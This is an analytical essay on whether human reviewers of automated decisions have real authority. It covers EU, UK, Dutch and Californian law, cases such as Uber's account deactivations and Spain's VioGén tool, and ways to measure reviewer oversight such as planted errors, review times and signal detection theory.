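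Frequent agreement with a system does not by itself prove that a reviewer relies on it heavily, since a careful reviewer may seldom disagree with a good system. Where people do rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS recommends that deployers, as a precaution, presume the decision is automated and treat the system as if it operated alone. Its example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final choice between prosecution and a rehabilitation programme, but they often followed the tool. The EDPS offers this recommendation as practical advice and expressly says that it is not interpreting the law.

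### Uber's symbolic reviews

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after concluding that they had committed fraud. The drivers lost a large part of their income, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) reports that Uber had no personal contact with them. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, so the decisions were not solely automated. A lower court in Amsterdam accepted this argument in 2021.

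On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the facts of Uber's human reviews and found them to be only a symbolic act, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports. This is the clearest judicial answer so far to a company that points to a human in the loop. However, the lower court had reached a different conclusion about the same reviews, so the outcome can depend on how much proof a court demands from the company.

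The drivers were suing for information. A person affected by an automated decision that falls under Article 22 can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Appeal decided three cases that day, including one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on all three, explains that the court granted most of the drivers' requests about how the companies' algorithms work. The finding about symbolic reviews concerns Uber's deactivations, not the Ola case.

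Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The penalties were for withholding information, and no court fined Uber for weak human review.

A newer Dutch case involves no reviewer at all. In a collective action, WIE International claims that Uber breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay for each ride and chooses who is offered the work. Even a nominal reviewer would be hard to add, because the software makes these decisions while a customer waits for a car.

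### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 determines whether a decision counts as automated. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that filter job applications.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

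- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

This gives the recruiter information and a working button, but it doesn't help a recruiter who already doubts a rejection and is afraid of the manager.

Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. One reviewer can therefore refuse a match without a second signature. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the rule.

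Article 26 applies to deployers and comes closer to the recruiter's problem. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. The Act does not define support, but a natural interpretation includes time to read the application, since reviewers can't use their training without it. Protection from a manager who resents refusals could also count as support, or as part of authority.

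The employer could argue that staffing levels are its own choice, because Article 26 preserves a deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures. This argument looks weak when the staffing makes the oversight impossible, but courts have not yet had to decide.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, which have to describe the oversight measures. If those instructions stated that a reviewer needs five minutes per application, an employer who allowed 10 seconds would be in breach, however "support" is interpreted. But a provider has little commercial reason to tell customers that they would need 30 recruiters to oversee its product.

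None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in the AI part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which it adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

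### "Meaningful" in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, but the Act itself has nothing on time, procedure or pressure from managers.

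It also changed what happens when a decision fails the test. An organisation may generally make significant decisions by software alone, as long as it informs the people affected and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An employer whose recruiters merely click to approve the software's decisions therefore usually owes applicants these safeguards. In the EU, such a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies.

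In its guidance on AI and data protection, which it wrote for the old Article 22, the ICO says reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and must weigh it up and consider other relevant factors. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The ICO could use the complaint about IPIC to explain whether the extra work of rejecting a recommendation also matters.

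The Dutch data protection authority has addressed working conditions in more detail. Its 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention covers reviewers, the technology, the work process and how the organisation is run. The authority recognises that time pressure, an unclear role or a badly designed screen can undermine a review. This approach fits the evidence from patent offices and job centres much better than a test of authority and competence does. But the guidance helps organisations comply with the GDPR and does not create new duties, so a Dutch recruiter could not rely on it to sue over the 10 seconds.

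### California's definition, and doctors who must decide

California's privacy agency has written the most precise definition of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as employment, housing and health care. The rules do not apply if a human reviewer is involved, which means that the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

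The second requirement rules out the recruiter who spends 10 seconds on an application if the relevant information in it takes longer to read. The third connects authority to the reviewer's own analysis, so a recruiter who needs a manager's agreement to change a decision may not qualify. But a recruiter who has enough time and is allowed to change any decision alone appears to satisfy all three, even if they lose a bonus for doing so.

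An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that becomes a key factor in it. That draft was closer to the SCHUFA ruling, but the agency dropped the wording in 2025 after businesses objected. The reviewer matters more under the final version, so businesses have more reason to have one. Businesses already using covered technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

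For health insurance, some US states go beyond a definition and require a clinician to decide. A California law in force since January 2025 bars insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that determination, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little from arguing, as Cigna does about PxDx, that its process is not an algorithm.

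Arizona passed a similar law in 2025. It requires a medical director to individually review any denial that involves medical judgment, exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Both states regulate what the doctor does as well as who signs. Neither sets a minimum review time. Federal law also overrides much state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, the kind of plan for which naviHealth used nH Predict.

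### Applying the tests to 10 seconds

The table compares the recruiter who has 10 seconds with a second recruiter who has five minutes but loses a bonus for refusing too often. For the health insurance law, the reviewer is a doctor in the same position.

| Test | 10 seconds per case | Enough time, but a penalty for refusing | Result of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the guidelines | Fails | Unclear | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
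| SCHUFA ruling | Fails if the system's proposals nearly always stand and the ruling covers a company's own system | The same | The same |
| AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027) | Probably fails, for lack of support | Unclear | The deployer is in breach |
| UK Article 22A | Probably fails | Unclear | Safeguards apply, with limits on sensitive data |
| California's privacy rules | Fails | Probably passes | Notice, an explanation on request and often a right to opt out |
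| California's health insurance law | Fails | Passes if the doctor considers the whole case | The insurer is in breach |

The 10-second recruiter does badly on almost every test, because most of the tests require some examination of the case. The law therefore requires more than a formal right to refuse. But the answers in that column assume that an application takes five minutes to read. If the job requires a truck licence and the applicant has none, 10 seconds may be enough. A company defending a fast review will argue that its cases are like this, and challenging that argument will require someone who knows the work well.

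The law does much less to address the second recruiter's situation. Most of these tests describe what the reviewer must know, do and be allowed to do, and an employer can penalize refusals while still meeting those requirements on paper. In the cost model, an employer could raise the refusal threshold to 100% through penalties alone and still have a strong argument that its reviewer has authority.

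### Rules that protect the person who refuses

Some narrower laws set better rules for human review than the general laws on data and AI do. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as Uber, requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems effectively. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for doing their job. These rules address both workload and fear of retaliation. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

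The directive protects staff who oversee and evaluate what the system does to workers, but it is less clear whether it protects everyone who approves an individual deactivation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so nobody has had time to see how it works. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, warns that workers rely on the GDPR for some of the information they need to prove a violation, so a weaker GDPR could make the directive harder to use.

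US federal regulations bar most private health plans from basing a claims reviewer's hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely that person is to support denials. The rule would cover a reviewer who approves denials proposed by software, although it is not about AI. It guards only against pressure to deny claims, which makes sense if the main danger is an insurer that wants to save money. A similar rule for recruiters could forbid employers from rewarding them for agreeing with the AI system, whatever it proposes.

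### Why a company might hire someone to click

If human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automation, a company has a reason to add a human as cheaply as it can. The employer with 2,400 proposed rejections a day needs 30 recruiters to read each application for five minutes, since each can read 80 a day. One recruiter could approve all 2,400 by clicking every 10 seconds. If regulators accepted those clicks as human involvement, the employer could avoid the restrictions on automated decisions for a thirtieth of the cost of a real review.

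Mondaq's *Profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, a guide for businesses, says a company cannot get round the restrictions by having a person nominally supervise. Two European rulings support this. The CJEU looked at how much influence a score had, and the Amsterdam appeal court looked at what Uber's reviews involved in practice. American courts have sometimes been more willing to rely on formal discretion, as Wisconsin's Supreme Court did in *Loomis*, although that case was about fair sentencing, not whether a decision was automated.

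A rejected applicant also has no way of knowing that a recruiter spent 10 seconds on the application, because the applicant sees only the employer's letter. If the employer says a person decided, it will also say it doesn't have to explain the software, and the applicant may have to go to court to learn enough to challenge that. Uber's drivers succeeded with the help of a union and a campaign group, but it took them years.

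An honest alternative would often take about as much staff time as the pretence. Suppose the employer openly lets software reject applicants and offers a real review to anyone who objects. If 5% object, recruiters would have 120 reviews a day. At five minutes each, these would take 600 minutes, or the time of one and a half recruiters. Those who object would get a proper reading, but the other 95% would still get none, including some with good cases who didn't know they could object.

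Article 22 may block this alternative. The employer would have to show that automation is necessary for entering into a contract, or get explicit consent that job applicants could freely refuse, and both are difficult. A strict rule against automation can therefore encourage companies to disguise it.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would loosen the rule so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Its later article *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft by the member states had dropped the change. But a draft of 21 May 2026 from the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, appears to combine the two positions. It describes Article 22 as a right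 again, but its explanatory text still allows automated contract decisions that a human could have made.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and talks can begin once the European Parliament has adopted its own, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Until the two agree, Article 22 stays as it is. The Commission's change would give organisations less reason to hire nominal reviewers, because they could more easily automate decisions openly, but it would do this by removing some of the protection that those reviewers are hired to get around.

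Companies gain less under the AI Act from pretending that a human decides, because the Act's duties depend mainly on what the system is for. A hiring system stays in the high-risk category even if a recruiter clicks to approve its output. The Act makes an exception for systems that do not materially influence a decision, for instance because they only do preparatory work, and a provider might cite the human reviewer to claim it. But the exception is never available for systems that profile individuals, and most software that ranks job applicants does so.

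## How to test whether a reviewer's authority is real

An employer who wants to know whether its reviewers really can refuse will probably look first at the override rate, the share of cases in which they reject the system's output. The software already records it, so the figure costs nothing. But it means little unless the employer also knows how often the system is wrong. Here are four reviewers who each see 400 payments a day:

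| Reviewer | Wrong payments | Caught | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 8 | 8 | 98% |
| Overloaded, with random checks | 8 | 1.4 | 99.7% |
| Perfect, with a more accurate agent | 1.4 | 1.4 | 99.7% |
| Refuses eight payments at random | 8 | 0.2 | 98% |

The overloaded reviewer has the same approval rate as a perfect reviewer whose agent gets only 0.35% of payments wrong. The last reviewer has the same approval rate as the perfect reviewer but catches almost none of the wrong payments. If the company responded to a low override rate by requiring every reviewer to refuse at least 2% of payments, refusing at random would be the easiest way to comply.

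### The 95% figure from Spain

The best-known figure of this kind is how often Spanish police officers agree with VioGén, 95% of the time. VioGén is software that estimates how likely a victim of domestic violence is to be attacked again. An officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions, and the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. A woman at a high level gets police patrols, while one at a low level gets little more than follow-up calls.

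The EDPS took the 95% figure from Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, quoted the figure from a 2014 study rather than measuring it, and the Interior Ministry never gave Eticas access to the system's data. Spanish officials did give a similar figure a decade after that study, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

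Eticas also points out that officers can raise the level but cannot lower it. Recorded agreement therefore includes cases where an officer wanted a lower level. If officers think the level is too low in 5% of cases and too high in another 20%, they raise the 5% and have to leave the 20% alone, so the records show 95% agreement although officers disagreed with a quarter of the results. The rule may well be sensible, since it stops a dismissive officer from taking protection away from a victim.

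There are several possible reasons why officers rarely raise the level. The tool may be good. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such tools, called it "among the best things available" in AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), though in 2024 he told the New York Times that its effectiveness remained unclear. Officers may also lack time. In some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims, and Eticas cites an observation that officers relied more on the software when the pandemic increased their workload. Raising the level also commits the police to more protection, which an overstretched station may struggle to provide. An officer could therefore doubt the software and still have a reason to leave its rating unchanged.

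The outcomes also don't show whether officers should have raised the risk levels. About 14% of women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible risk reported being harmed again, but some harm is expected even when those ratings are correct. In a judicial review of 98 women killed after an assessment, 55 had been at one of the two lowest levels. That is a terrible number, but those levels cover more than 80% of active cases. Women at higher levels were therefore overrepresented among those killed, so the tool does seem to provide some information about risk.

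An override rate does not show whether reviewers had enough information to disagree with a rating. Lobna Hemid's husband killed her in 2022, seven weeks after VioGén rated her at low risk. Her neighbours told the New York Times that the police had not interviewed them, and Hemid had been tired and wanted to end her own interview. Even an officer with full authority to raise her risk level might not have known enough to do so.

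The 95% figure also predates the current system. The police have used a new version, VioGén 2, since October 2024, and a new protocol took effect on 1 July 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, 2025). The reform removed the "no risk" category and made officers collect more information about the victim's circumstances (Sanz Gallardo, *IA que sugiere soluciones*, 2026). Sanz Gallardo still uses the figure as evidence that human supervision had become a formality, but it shows only that officers rarely raised the risk level under the old system.

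### Planting known errors

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking oversight under the EU's AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist, with questions such as whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button, or researchers can test whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them. Testing is expensive and needs people who know how to run experiments, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it when the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. But the payments reviewer would pass the checklist with no unclear results and still let most of the wrong payments through.

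A company can run an inexpensive version of the test during ordinary work by planting cases it knows to be bad. Suppose the payments company plants two wrong payments a day for 25 working days, and its software blocks any the reviewer approves before money is sent. The reviewer catches 9 of the 50. For the next 25 days, the company cuts the workload from 400 payments a day to 80, and the reviewer catches 40 of another 50.

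| Payments a day | Planted errors caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9 of 50 | 18% | 10% to 31% |
| 80 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |

The confidence interval is the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. These two ranges are far apart, so luck is a very poor explanation for the improvement. The company now knows that this reviewer can recognise most of the errors but misses them under the normal workload. With only 10 planted payments in each period, the same rates would have been nearly useless, because catching 2 of 10 fits any true rate from 6% to 51%, and catching 8 of 10 fits any from 49% to 94%. Alternating busy and quiet weeks would be better still, because the reviewer may have learned during the first 25 days what planted payments look like.

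Reviewers can game the test if every planted invoice comes from a supplier nobody has heard of, because they will soon look for unfamiliar suppliers and nothing else. Managers can game it too, by planting easy errors or letting slip that this is a test week. The company's own record of wrong payments is a natural source of realistic errors, but it contains only the errors somebody noticed. A reviewer who refuses every payment catches all 50 planted errors, so the company also has to count how many good payments each reviewer stops.

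### Airport baggage screening

Airports use planted cases every day. In Threat Image Projection (TIP), software inserts pictures of fictional weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags at unpredictable intervals, and immediately tells the screener whether they caught or missed each one. The EDPS recommends TIP as a model for keeping reviewers alert, along with other "awareness checkpoints" such as short questions about the state of the system.

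Planting fake bombs should help screeners catch real ones, because people overlook things they rarely find. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2005, people searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Real bombs are far rarer than that, and planting fake ones makes targets more common.

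The EDPS gives no figures for how much TIP improves the detection of real weapons, which are hard to get because nobody knows how many real weapons go through unseen. An airport can track the share of fictional weapons its screeners catch, but a screener who gets better at spotting the pictures in the software's library may be no better at spotting a weapon that isn't in it.

TIP also tests attention much more than authority. A screener who flags a fictional gun finds out at once that it was a test, so no passenger misses a flight and no supervisor has to defend the delay. A payments company that copied this feature would learn whether reviewers notice errors, but not whether they would delay a colleague's delivery because of one. To learn that, it would have to wait a few days after a reviewer refused a planted payment before revealing the test, so that the colleague and the manager would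 respond as if the payment were real.

### Inability and reluctance

A reviewer may catch few planted errors because they can't tell good payments from bad, or because they can but rarely refuse. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to distinguish these two causes. The theory assumes that each payment gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong, and that the reviewer refuses when this evidence passes a personal cut-off. Wrong payments give stronger evidence on average, but some good payments give stronger evidence than some wrong ones.

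Sensitivity is the distance between the averages for wrong and right payments, and it measures how well the reviewer can tell them apart. The criterion is the position of the cut-off. Zero is neutral, and a high positive criterion means that the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before refusing. If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, both can be calculated from the share of wrong payments refused (the hit rate) and the share of right payments refused (the false-alarm rate):

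sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(18%) is −0.92. Two hypothetical reviewers each catch 9 of the 50 planted errors, or 18%. The erratic reviewer also refuses 10% of correct payments (z = −1.28), while the reluctant reviewer refuses only 0.1% (z = −3.09).

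| | Erratic reviewer | Reluctant reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments refused | 18% | 18% |
| Right payments refused | 10% | 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | −0.92 + 1.28 = 0.37 | −0.92 + 3.09 = 2.17 |
| Criterion | ½ × (0.92 + 1.28) = 1.10 | ½ × (0.92 + 3.09) = 2.00 |
| Daily cost of mistakes now | 734 | 657 |
| Daily cost with a neutral criterion | 677 | 219 |

The costs use the earlier figures of 100 for a wrong payment and 2 for a needless stop. Right payments outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, but a wrong payment costs 50 times as much as a needless stop, so the best criterion for the company is very close to zero. Moving to that criterion would cut the reluctant reviewer's losses by two thirds. It would hardly help the erratic reviewer, who needs training, better evidence on the screen or a different job.

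A manager who looked only at the override rate would probably have judged the two reviewers the other way round. The erratic reviewer refuses about 10% of all payments and looks vigilant, while the reluctant one refuses less than 0.5% and looks like a rubber stamp.

Penalties for refusing would raise a reviewer's criterion, and so would a sincere belief that the agent is hardly ever wrong, so a high criterion does not show why the reviewer is reluctant. A lack of time can also produce a high criterion, even in a reviewer who is not reluctant. The overloaded payments reviewer catches about 17% of the wrong payments and stops almost none of the right ones, which is nearly the same result as the reluctant reviewer's, although nobody has made this reviewer afraid to refuse. The formulas assume that the reviewer examines every case in the same way, which an overloaded reviewer does not have time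 to do.

### How long each case took

The company can test whether reviewers really check payments before approving them by looking at the time spent on each one. It first has to time real checks to find the least time one takes, and then count the approvals that took less. It should not use the average, because a reviewer who averages 60 seconds may be spending 10 seconds on 83% of payments and five minutes on the others.

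If the reviewer spent 10 seconds on each planted payment they approved, they never examined it. If they spent five minutes and opened the delivery record, lack of time doesn't explain the approval, and the company should ask what stopped them from refusing.

Review times are much better evidence that a check was skipped than that it was done. A reviewer who approves an invoice in 10 seconds can't have done a five-minute check, but one who keeps it open for five minutes may have been answering email. If a company locks the approve button for five minutes, every recorded time will be long enough, but the reviews may be no better.

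### What happens after a refusal

Gaube and colleagues note that detecting errors works as a form of oversight only if the errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them and the available interventions are effective. Planted cases and timing don't test the last condition. To test it, the company has to track what happens to refusals after the reviewer submits them.

The simplest measure is the share of refusals that still stand after, say, 60 days. Suppose the reviewer refuses 100 payments and managers release 50. The share is 50% whether or not the managers were right to release them. If all 50 payments were fine, the managers did their job, but if 45 were wrong, the reviewer has very little real authority. The company should therefore calculate the share separately for refusals that turned out to be correct. Planted payments also help here because the company knows they are wrong,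 so a manager who releases one after the reviewer refuses it has overruled a correct refusal.

A high survival rate can be misleading when refusals are rare. A reviewer who has learned to refuse only when they are 90% sure will see most of their refusals upheld, but the doubtful payments they no longer question are not counted. Managers can also improve the figure by persuading reviewers to withdraw refusals before they count, and the agent may resubmit a refused bill under a new number. Checking whether the supplier eventually got the money is safer than checking whether the refusal is still marked as valid.

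The company should also find out what happened to the people who refused. It can compare appraisals, bonuses and contract renewals between reviewers who refuse often and others with similar cases, taking into account how many of the refusals were right. Most employers have too few reviewers for this to prove much. Suppose 6 of the 20 who refuse most lose their contracts, compared with 2 of the other 20. If refusing had no effect on renewals, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 24% of the time.

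An employer can also give another reason for dismissing a reviewer who refused, and often there is one. A record without punishments does not prove that refusing is safe either. If everyone has been afraid to refuse since a colleague lost a job for it five years ago, there will be no recent refusers to punish.

### A judgment before the system's output

The most informative measure is what reviewers would have decided alone. Having them record their own decision before they see the AI's output provides this measure and is also a remedy for automation bias. The EDPS suggests doing this for work that isn't urgent.

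With VioGén, each officer could choose a risk level before seeing the software's. Suppose two police forces each do this for 1,000 cases and then raise the software's level in 50 of them, or 5%. In the first force, the officers' initial level was higher than the software's in only those 50 cases, so they acted on every such disagreement. In the second, it was higher in 300 cases, and the officers accepted the software's lower level in 250. Both forces have the same override rate, but officers in the second deferred to the software in five out of six such disagreements.

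A good tool should sometimes change a reviewer's mind, so giving way to it is not always a mistake. The company or police force therefore has to count how often reviewers switch from a right judgment to a wrong one, as the study of pathologists did, but that count still doesn't separate reviewers who were persuaded from those who were afraid to disagree. If supervisors can read the judgments reviewers record before seeing the software's recommendation, nervous reviewers will start to guess the recommendation and write that down.

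The method also doesn't suit every review step. The payments reviewer sees only invoices that the agent proposes to pay, so the reviewer knows the agent's answer as soon as an invoice appears. To use the method here, the company would have to mix in invoices that the agent had rejected.

Interviews can help explain reviewers' decisions. Researchers learned largely through interviews that the Polish counsellors who almost never overrode their software were critical of it. An interviewer from outside the company might ask when the reviewer last refused something and what happened next, or show them a planted payment they had approved and ask what they thought at the time. But people forget things and make their motives sound better than they were, and the unhappiest may be the most eager to talk. If the employer picks the interviewees or reads the transcripts, interviewees will mostly say that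 everything is fine.

### Fear or inattention

Only some of these measures distinguish a reviewer who did not notice the error from one who noticed it and did not dare to refuse:

| Measure | Reviewer who did not notice | Reviewer who did not dare |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Low | Low |
| Planted errors caught | Few | Few |
| Time on the missed cases | Often too short | May be long enough |
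| First judgment on the missed cases | "Approve" | "Refuse", then changed |
| Correct refusals that survive | Most of them | Often few |
| Treatment of people who refuse | Normal | Often worse |
| Interview about a missed case | Surprised by the error | Remembers the doubt |

First judgments and interviews separate the two best. The override rate and the planted cases do not separate them at all. Whether refusals stand and what happens to reviewers who refuse are evidence about the employer, and show whether a reviewer would have good reason to be afraid.

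One person may belong in both columns, because a reviewer whose refusals are always overruled will eventually stop looking for errors. They will approve in 10 seconds, record no doubts and be surprised by what they missed. An investigator who tested only this person would recommend attention training and overlook that the overruling caused the inattention.

The company could test a reviewer's authority by changing the working conditions over four periods of 25 working days, with 50 planted payments in each. One period would keep the normal conditions, and another would allow five minutes per payment. A third would keep the normal workload but let every refusal take effect at once, with no form, no manager's signature and no mention in the appraisal. The last would combine both changes. If the catch rate rises when refusals are protected and the workload stays the same, fear or a sense of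 futility had been holding the reviewer back. If it doesn't rise, the company still can't be sure that its reviewers feel free to refuse, because someone who has seen a colleague lose a contract may not trust a promise that lasts five weeks.

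## Whether reviewers should have more power

A company that finds its reviewers are afraid to refuse can make refusing safer, but it should first ask whether the extra refusals would improve the results. In two large American studies, people who were free to overrule software often did so, and on average this seems to have made the results worse.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for simple service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. Applicants filled in a long online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the ratings but didn't have to follow them. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training, so the firms badly wanted people who would stay. The ratings helped, as workers hired after a site introduced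 them stayed about 25% longer.

When a manager hired a lower-rated applicant, each higher-rated applicant left without a job counted as one exception. For example, if six greens and four lower-rated yellows apply for two jobs and the manager hires one of each, that makes five exceptions, one for each green not hired. Hiring two yellows would have made 12, the most possible, so this manager's exception rate is 5/12, or 42%. The average rate in the study, which covered 445 managers and 91,000 hires, was 22%.

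Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same site who had similar applicants. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired workers whose tenures were about 6% shorter.

Meeting the applicants does not seem to have helped managers tell which greens were weak. The study compared applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later with those hired ahead of them. When a manager had hired a red applicant first, the greens and yellows hired later stayed 14% and 12% longer than the red. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, a gap small enough to be chance. At the firms that measured hourly output, the managers' choices were no more productive either.

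The study's data record who started work but not who received an offer, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks the same as one who ignored the test. The results held up in months with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, when this confusion should be less common. Hoffman and colleagues also warn against applying the findings to more skilled work. The managers in the study rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

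### Judges who overruled a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of all cases and in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention.

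A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the researchers could use those defendants' outcomes to estimate how the people detained by other judges would have behaved.

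The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug problems and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

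A court can't easily let only its best six judges override the algorithm, because the estimates show roughly how many judges beat it but are too imprecise to identify them reliably.

### When a reviewer's authority is worth having

The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and in which they rarely asked the defendant anything. Most of the information they had was also available to the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues cite a contrasting study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more. Hoffman and colleagues similarly mention research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals added useful information missing from the applicants' CVs.

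More authority is likely to help if the reviewer has, or can get, information the system lacks. A payments reviewer, for example, can phone the warehouse to ask whether the goods arrived. A recruiter who only rereads the application the software has already scored has much less to add.

How much power reviewers should have also depends on whether they can replace a decision or only stop an action. A hiring manager who makes an exception puts one person in another's place, so if a good exception helps as much as a bad one hurts, more than half of them need to be right. The payments reviewer can only stop a payment. If a wrong payment costs 100 and a needless stop costs 2, the company gains as long as more than one refusal in 51 is correct. A company can therefore give its reviewers wide power to stop an action and much narrower power to substitute their own decision.

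This reasoning fails when stopping is itself harmful. A judge who refuses to release a defendant keeps that person in jail, which does far more harm than holding an invoice until the next day.

### Giving reviewers fewer cases

The obvious solution for reviewers who lack time is to send them fewer cases. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four small groups of people from psychology and computer science 82 test answers that an AI had graded, and 20 minutes to check them, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. These are the impressions of about a dozen people and don't show which approach caught more errors, but the payments reviewer's numbers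 are also evidence for checking only selected cases.

The choice should depend on how much harm an action could do and whether anybody could undo it. A 10% chance of losing 100 to an unfamiliar bank account is an expected loss of 10. A 3% chance of overpaying a regular supplier by 300 looks about as bad, with an expected loss of 9. But if the company can recover 90% of an overpayment by deducting it from the supplier's next bill, that expected loss falls to 0.9, and a careful check is more useful for the unfamiliar account.

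The AI system should not decide alone which cases go to a human reviewer. Babylon Health's symptom checker, one of the EDPS's examples of a system that did not detect its own limits, sometimes missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. If a clinic had asked a doctor to look only at the cases the software rated as serious, the doctor would never have seen those patients. A fixed rule that requires review for certain amounts or types of action is cruder, but it applies even when the AI has misjudged the case.

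A cap on the number of cases per reviewer protects the time that selection frees up, because otherwise a manager can fill that time with more work. The closest thing to a test comes from the patent examiners, who granted more patents as their hours per application shrank, although nobody capped their workload.

If the cap is 80 payments a day, the company also needs a rule for the 81st. If payments above the cap go out unchecked, the agent's busiest days will be its least supervised. If they wait, the queue grows and the company has to hire another reviewer or slow the agent down. The cap has to count checks of roughly equal length, or a manager could meet it by bundling ten payments into one "case".

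### Toyota's cord

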